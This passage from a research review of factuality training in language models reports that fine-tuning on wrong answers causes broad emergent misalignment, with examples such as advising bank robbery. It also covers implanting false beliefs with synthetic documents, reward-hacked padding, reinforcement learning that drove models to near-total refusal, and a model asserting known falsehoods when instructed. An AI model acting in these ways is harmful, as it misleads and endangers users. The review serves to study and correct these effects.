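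Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on wrong answers in one field can make it misaligned on unrelated prompts. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, maths and science. Each question had a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers. They then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Factual errors alone didn't count. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a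 Ponzi scheme.

The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits it into separate features. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they named "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that training on wrong advice strengthens the ones likely to give such advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in pre-training text.

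This resembles the truthful-speaker hypothesis, but the character is a villain rather than someone who just gets facts wrong. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. A different feature, linked to sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. The model's representations of malice and falsehood therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

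### Answers the model itself disbelieves

Anthropic's persona vectors are another way to measure such changes. Each is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to hallucinate, flatter or be "evil". In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that training a model on maths problems with invalid solutions made it more evil. They also found that how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait it then showed.

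In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) extended the maths experiment to trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted wrong answers into five levels by how wrong they were, and trained Qwen3.6 27B on each level separately. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a low-level answer is Madrid and a top-level answer is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. Although none of the training answers are harmful advice, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the least wrong maths solutions to over 60% after training on the most wrong. In every subject, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became.

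This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, where subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Their models often gave absurd or satirical answers after training on obviously wrong advice, which counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues next changed a single fact at a time, using 12 recent events about which the model strongly favoured the true outcome. They wrote two sets of training answers for each false outcome. For one set, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model saw only questions and answers. Afterwards, a probe gave each statement a truth score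 $s$, and they measured how far the true fact still outranked the false one:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

The denominator is the spread of scores on unrelated statements. If $m$ is positive, the model still represents the true fact as truer, even though its answers assert the false one. For the first set of answers, $m$ correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one group of test questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto didn't fit the pattern. The answers based on a coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most models trained on them came to represent the false fact as true.

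The result matters for factuality training because a true correction can also contradict what a model believes, as the dark matter figure does in Becker and colleagues' example. If disbelief causes the harm, training on corrections alone could have the same side effect, and adding supporting explanations might reduce it. This is only a prediction, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not train on true corrections.

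### Lost knowledge or lost honesty

Most of these studies measure truthfulness or honesty, not how often a model invents facts when it lacks an answer. The original insecure-code model scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, worse than before training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Shifting the model's internal activity in a direction linked to honesty, taken from the original Llama model, raised the score to 79.4%. This is higher than before the bad training, so the training must have left intact the beliefs the model was misstating.

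Other evidence suggests that training on false answers mainly changes the answers a model generates. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers. The models then generated similar errors on new questions, but still assigned the true option a higher probability when given a list of options. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. A judge's ratings of the resulting models' medical answers differed by more than 50 points out of 100. The models' scores on multiple-choice medical exams stayed within one point of the original model's, so exam scores alone would not have revealed the damage.

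### How much false data it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of wrong answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, before the tests showed any change in behaviour.

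Honesty may be more sensitive to bad data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that adding 1% of bad data to ordinary training cut one honesty score by more than 20%, although Llama 3.1 8B's fell by only 8%. On a separate test of deception, Llama's rate did not rise noticeably until 30% of the data was bad, when it went from 25.7% to 30.6%, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose noticeably at 2%.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But size can't be a strict requirement, because Epifano's 14B model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time when half of its training data was bad medical advice. The type of data and the training settings probably matter as much as size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned,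 so stopping training early avoided both misalignment and loss of truthfulness in most cases.

A good test result doesn't prove that a training mixture is safe. GPT-4o trained on data that included 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to format them as Python strings, as in the insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model's TruthfulQA score didn't fall, but some of its answers to questions about fishing or the sea were misaligned.

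### Undoing the damage with correct answers

Epifano tested whether it is better to delete bad answers or correct them. The training set contained 6,849 bad medical answers and as many ordinary chat examples. One version left out a random selection of the bad answers, and another replaced those answers with correct ones to the same questions.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
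|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting bad answers barely lowered the rate from the untouched set's 28.5%, whereas correcting half of them cut it in half. Part of the benefit came from having more correct medical answers. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions lowered the rate to 23.1%.

Correct data also helped models that were already damaged. Epifano trained the models from the untouched set for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples of one kind. The quality scores are calculated from the published differences, and the original model scored 85.5.

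| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrections of the bad answers | 2.4% | about 75 |

Misalignment almost disappeared, but the medical answers remained worse than the original model's. A developer who finds errors in a training set can therefore repair the model's general behaviour without correcting those exact answers, although correct answers on the same subject work much better than unrelated chat. The training changed only a very small set of added weights, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

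Wang and colleagues needed even less data for their insecure-code model. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so correct answers from another field may suppress the broad effect without undoing what the model learned. The speed of such repairs is disputed. Epifano cites a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared after the researchers matched the length of the answers.

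A retrained model can also keep some of its old behaviour. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompts resembled the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

### Statements labelled as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a warning label stops a model from learning a false claim. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that presented it as true, mixed with ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one version, each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer warning also listed the false claims. Both warnings weakened belief in blatant falsehoods,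 such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, but didn't seem to use this ability during training.

A different instruction did keep a model from believing false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained it on chats that began by stating that the facts were false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When tested without that instruction, the model didn't believe any of them. Slocum and colleagues think it learned the claims as part of a role and not as facts about the world. This could also explain why the false answers of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did so much harm. Before training, they had removed the instruction to lie, so the model saw false answers with no explanation for them.

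Keeping the training instruction at test time is also risky. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. With the same instruction at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, although the instruction was to answer those questions truthfully. When the wrong training answers came from another model, the figure was 21.6%.

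Models can learn to use labels if the training data show what the labels mean. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on definitions marked with one of two random tags, only one of which marked definitions that agreed with other training examples. The model later absorbed new definitions more readily if they carried the reliable tag. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that it made little difference whether false claims were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or none. An informal experiment by the LessWrong user gabeorosan suggests that familiar cues reduce belief more than a bare denial does. Attributing a text to a well-known fiction writer, or quoting a credible expert who rejects it, significantly reduced belief in it.

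A model that repeats a false claim may still not act on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that eight models trained on false documents gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. In a game whose choices depended on the same fact, they picked the false option only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that implanted facts carried over to tasks such as writing code for an oven. They attribute this to the variety of their training documents, because the facts carried over much less when models were trained on paraphrases of the same text.

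### Truth, style or disbelief

The rival explanation for these broad effects is that models learn mainly the tone, format or level of confidence of the training examples, not whether they are true. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that prompts were more likely to draw an "evil" answer if the original model represented them as similar to the training data. Changing the format of that data also changed the effect significantly. They found no general direction for misalignment that worked across models, and argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that misalignment uses a set of persona directions that exist before fine-tuning and can be separated from style. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still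 disagree about why such narrow training generalises so broadly.

However, style and confidence can't fully explain the misalignment. For their maths and trivia data, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gave the same style instructions for correct and wrong answers, including a ban on hedging. In the single-fact experiment, the true and false versions differed only in the fact, and only the false versions raised misalignment, so the model must have responded to the content. Epifano also had a model reword a tenth of the bad medical answers while keeping their advice, and misalignment stayed about the same (29.6% compared with 28.5%).

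But a model can disbelieve something true or believe something false, because its only access to the truth is what it learned in pre-training. False facts did less harm when the model came to believe them. These experiments therefore show more about honesty than about factuality. They give developers good reason to remove or correct false answers that a model disbelieves, but much less reason to hope that training on true answers in a few subjects will make a model more accurate in all the others.

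## Whether the gains survive independent testing

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the people who developed the methods, each using their own model, questions and fact-checker. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and Meta's on-policy reinforcement learning, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each original setup as closely as they could, then trained the same model with each method and ran the same tests on every version. None of the published results reproduced in full, and on the shared tests no method clearly beat the untrained model. But several of the rebuilds were much smaller than the originals, so the shared-test result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems.

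### Each method in its original setup

| Method | What the researchers tested | Published result | Result in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FLAME** | Llama-2 70B, retrained | Biography score 5.6 points above ordinary training; 51.2% win rate | 2.6 points above; 37.7% win rate |
| **FactAlign** | The released Llama 3 8B model | F1 up 7.3 points | F1 up 2.7 points |
| **FactAlign** | Gemma 2B, retrained without general preference data | F1 up 24.8 points with that data | F1 down 2.6 points |
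| **KnowRL** | The released 7B model | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| **FactGRPO** | Llama 3.1 8B, with a tenth of the training | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| **FAITH** | Llama 3 8B, without the retrieval stage | Precision up 1.2 points from reinforcement learning | Up 0.3 points |

The test of FLAME was the most thorough, because the researchers retrained all four of its 70B models and updated all of their weights. They had to replace the unreleased reward models and the version of GPT-4 that judged helpfulness, which OpenAI has retired. Both their FLAME model and their ordinarily trained model scored higher on biographies than the originals, but the ordinarily trained model improved more (from 42.3 to 51.6), which cut FLAME's advantage by about half. FLAME led by 2.5 points on fact-seeking requests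 and was slightly behind on a third set of prompts.

Independent testing did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. FLAME's model won far fewer than half of its comparisons with the ordinarily trained model, and correcting for length raised its win rate only to 38.6%. It was already behind after the SFT stage, when it won 19.3% of comparisons with that same opponent and the ordinary SFT model won 26.1%. The substitute reward models may explain part of the loss. Becker and colleagues, who rebuilt only the SFT stage on a 4B model, found no gain in accuracy. FLAME's factuality gain therefore seems real but modest on the model its developers designed it for.

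FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, a strict improvement in Tian and colleagues' sense. The gain persisted when the researchers replaced web search with Wikipedia. The question set had changed since the original study, so the size of this gain isn't directly comparable with the original one. The failed retraining is weaker evidence because it left out the general preference data, and the original study had also found no gain without that data.

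KnowRL's result reproduced only because its developers measured accuracy on just the questions a model attempts. On 500 SimpleQA questions, this score nearly tripled even though the trained model gave fewer correct answers. The starting model declined 10.2% of the questions and got 9 of the other 449 right (2.0%), while the released KnowRL model declined 93.0% and got 2 of the other 35 right (5.7%).

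KnowRL's training was also fragile. The released settings use a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. With that rate, or without the introductory SFT stage, at least 97% of the model's training answers ended up as refusals, a likely outcome given KnowRL's generous reward for refusing. With the SFT stage and the paper's settings, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

The FactGRPO rebuild shows little about the published method because it ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell, but the average reward had hardly changed, so the model had barely begun to learn the rewarded behavior.

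### Five methods on one model

To compare the methods, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one and used the same graders throughout. The tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all of TruthfulQA, 495 biographies and 253 fact-seeking requests. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the other published figures. The last column counts only claims relevant to the request.

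| Training | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: F1 at 20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
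| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was FAITH's precision on biographies after removing irrelevant claims, which rose from 28.3% to 37.2%. That increase is an artefact of short answers. FAITH's SFT stage had trained it on short answers to trivia questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column, which was no longer significant when the researchers raised $K$, the number of claims that counts as full coverage, from 20 to 23.

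Some versions clearly did harm. FactGRPO raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 15.4% to 53.4%, while the share of correct answers rose by less than two points. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost 18 points and FAITH lost 25. Nearly all of this damage was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when FactGRPO scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH scored 16.5%. The short reinforcement learning stage that followed didn't cause the damage, though a longer one might have repaired it.

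### Which conclusions the small budgets weaken

The comparison could detect a difference of 0.017 in F1, so a gain as large as the one Meta published would have been obvious. It is unclear, though, whether the trained models fairly represent the methods. Amatya and colleagues used small adapters and mostly smaller training budgets than the originals. They also trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

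The shared test also departed from FLAME's central idea of training a model on its own answers. The training answers to factual requests came from Llama-2 70B, a different and much larger model, so the comparison can't show whether self-written answers help Llama 3.1 8B.

The choice of starting model probably also left less room for improvement. Four of the original studies measured at least some of their gains from models with little factuality training. Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they consistently got wrong, and the starting model in this comparison declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions before further fine-tuning, so a method that teaches caution had little to add.

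These limits most weaken the study's conclusion that it matters little whether training uses fixed preference data or on-policy reinforcement learning. After SFT, both kinds of training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three, so the experiment couldn't show much difference between them. The limits also mean that full-scale training could still work, especially for Meta's method.

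The finding about FLAME's helpfulness is more reliable because it comes from full training at 70B, as is the finding about KnowRL's refusals, which comes from a model that KnowRL's developers released. The null result applies only to the five methods tested. FactTune, for instance, was not one of them, and crowdworkers had found nearly the same gain in its precision as its automatic score showed.

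### Faults in the measures

The study's evidence about measurement depends less on the training budgets, because the researchers could score the same answers in different ways.

| Choice | Change | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant claims | Removed instead of counted | Precision fell 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on fact-seeking requests |
| Evidence | The person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | The untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0% |
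| Full coverage ($K$) | 29 claims instead of 5 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies fell from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Judge of short answers | An open model instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades changed |
| Answers without claims | Left out instead of scored as zero | FAITH's precision on fact-seeking requests rose from 10.1% to 78.1% |

The first row excludes FAITH, whose answers were too short to contain much padding. Each of the other methods produced between 178 and 223 biographies, out of 490, with at least one true but irrelevant claim. One FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The factual part of the reward for this answer was 0.93 out of 1. VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims separately and accepted bare song titles as supported facts.

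Some of these scoring choices changed how the models ranked. FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision on biographies than the untrained model when claims were checked against web search, but higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia. FactGRPO's lead over the untrained model in the Wikipedia check was statistically significant. Whether FactGRPO improved the model thus depends partly on the evidence source. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so the Wikipedia check counted many true claims as errors.

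The training rewards also gave conflicting results when Amatya and colleagues used each method's reward to score the other methods' answers. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model higher than FLAME's own model. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because every other model failed its format check. A model can therefore do well on its own training reward without doing better on any other measure.

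Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They judged that 24 were not claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim, and in those cases VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. It matched them on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

The measured precision is therefore probably too low. If those error rates applied to all biography claims, the untrained model's true precision would be around 57%, not 35%, though this estimate is very rough because the sample was not representative. The relevance filter was also too strict. The two people agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in the first row of the table are upper bounds.

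The audit was also limited because annotators could use only the search results and passages they were given, not their own knowledge or a new search. They could test whether the checker's judgments followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete or the claims were true.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

Even a real gain may apply only to the kind of request used in training. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore. They compared five preference methods, including DPO and KTO, and tested the models on biographies and three other tasks: open-ended requests on other subjects, questions with false premises (such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in physics, when his was the 1921 prize), and short questions about particular people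 and things.

They then tried to improve transfer with *atomic preferences*, which are training pairs about single facts:

1. ChatGPT splits the biographies in the original pairs into individual facts.
2. The model judges several times whether each fact is true or false.
3. The method keeps facts on which the model gives both right and wrong verdicts, since these are the ones it partly knows.
4. The right verdict becomes the preferred answer and the wrong one the rejected answer. These pairs join the original biography pairs in training.

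The table shows the results with DPO. The first two columns are FActScores and the others are accuracies.

| Model and training | Biographies | Other long answers | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Trained on biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| With atomic preferences | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama-2 7B, before | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
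| Trained on biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| With atomic preferences | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |

Training Llama 3 on biographies slightly improved its other long answers but made it worse on both kinds of question. The largest loss came from another preference method, RSO, which lowered accuracy on false premises from 82.9% to 47.3%. Llama-2 improved greatly on false premises, a result missing from Yuan and colleagues' summary of transfer as minimal gains or losses. Llama-2 started with a much lower score, so the effect of the same training may depend on what a model already does well.

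Poor transfer has two proposed explanations. In *under-alignment*, training hardly changes how the model answers unfamiliar requests. In *over-alignment*, the model learns something irrelevant from the training pairs, such as a habit of writing vaguely, and applies it too widely. To tell these apart, researchers checked whether the original model would have ranked each token in the trained model's answers lower. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in other long answers, so the researchers attribute the poor transfer to under-alignment.

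That explains why the other long answers improved so little, but not the 27-point fall on false premises, because a model whose behaviour had hardly changed wouldn't lose that much. The published analysis compared Llama-2's biographies with its other long answers and did not examine the questions on which Llama 3 got worse.

Atomic preferences raised the average score over the four tests with every preference method, by 3.45 points overall according to the paper. For Llama 3, the gain came mainly from recovered accuracy on questions, while scores on other long answers were lower with all five methods than with biography pairs alone. Its average with DPO also stayed below that of the untrained model (76.2 compared with 78.2), though three of the other methods raised the average above the untrained model's. For Llama-2, atomic preferences improved the other long answers too.

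As Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs, scores on long answers soon levelled off and accuracy on short questions dropped sharply. Pairs with a moderate difference in factuality, 0.1 to 0.2, transferred better to the other tasks than pairs with a large difference. Together with the losses on TruthfulQA in the shared comparison, these results suggest that developers should test models on short questions and false premises as well as on the long answers used in training. Training on more varied subjects may help, as it did for Mask-DPO, but that experiment tested new topics and not new kinds of task.

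### Errors and abstention in frontier models

These experiments used models of at most 70 billion parameters, and usually far fewer. Tests of the strongest current models show how far factuality has come in practice, although they can't isolate the effect of factuality training. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 short questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer without search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers, the two main measures are

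$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. A model that is right on 90% of questions and wrong on the other 10% therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

In November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score for declining every question. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score.

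Scores have since risen sharply. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 reached a net score of 67 in December 2026. The shares of wrong answers and the hallucination rates below are calculated from the published figures.

| Best model by net score | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
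|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 4.8 | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 57% |

The newer model gives more than twice as many correct answers and fewer than half as many wrong ones. But when it doesn't get a question right, it is no less likely than the older model to give a wrong answer. Most of the improvement must therefore come from knowing or recalling more facts rather than declining more often. The questions left in the new version are harder, so the comparison of hallucination rates is approximate.

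Other developers have made a different trade-off. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but neither is among the three highest net scores, which implies that they answer at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model that has learned very few facts can therefore have a low hallucination rate if it usually declines to answer when it lacks the information. Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the rankings, since Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions were almost the same across 86 models.

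In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers, ambiguous questions and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, the other widely used test. The near-duplicates included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly by keeping those that leading models got wrong. Allowing a reasonable range for numerical answers alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4, a change as large as some of the gains reported for factuality training. They also found that the automatic grader was inconsistent on hedged answers and approximate numbers.

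*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. A system card is a laboratory's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released. On a harder multilingual test, which used facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%. It also rejected false premises 80.0% of the time. Unlike the benchmark results for Fable 5.2, the multilingual figures show that the model declines most questions it can't answer.

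Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. It is also more willing to assert claims it knows to be false when instructed to, if it judges the harm to be low, though this is a matter of honesty rather than factuality.

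### How little laboratories disclose

None of these figures can be traced to a particular training method, because laboratories publish very little about how they train for factuality. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtered data and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and recognise its mistakes, but does not mention training against factual errors. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

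Even published error rates can be hard to interpret. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, and by the next day 4.2% again. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and test setup. Variation of that size can halve a rate as low as Astra's. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions.

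Astra's lead over its predecessor was large in every version of the announcement, so the improvement is fairly credible, but its cause is not public. Larger models, better pre-training data, longer reasoning and factuality training could all have contributed. Outsiders would need versions of the same model trained with and without each one to separate their effects.
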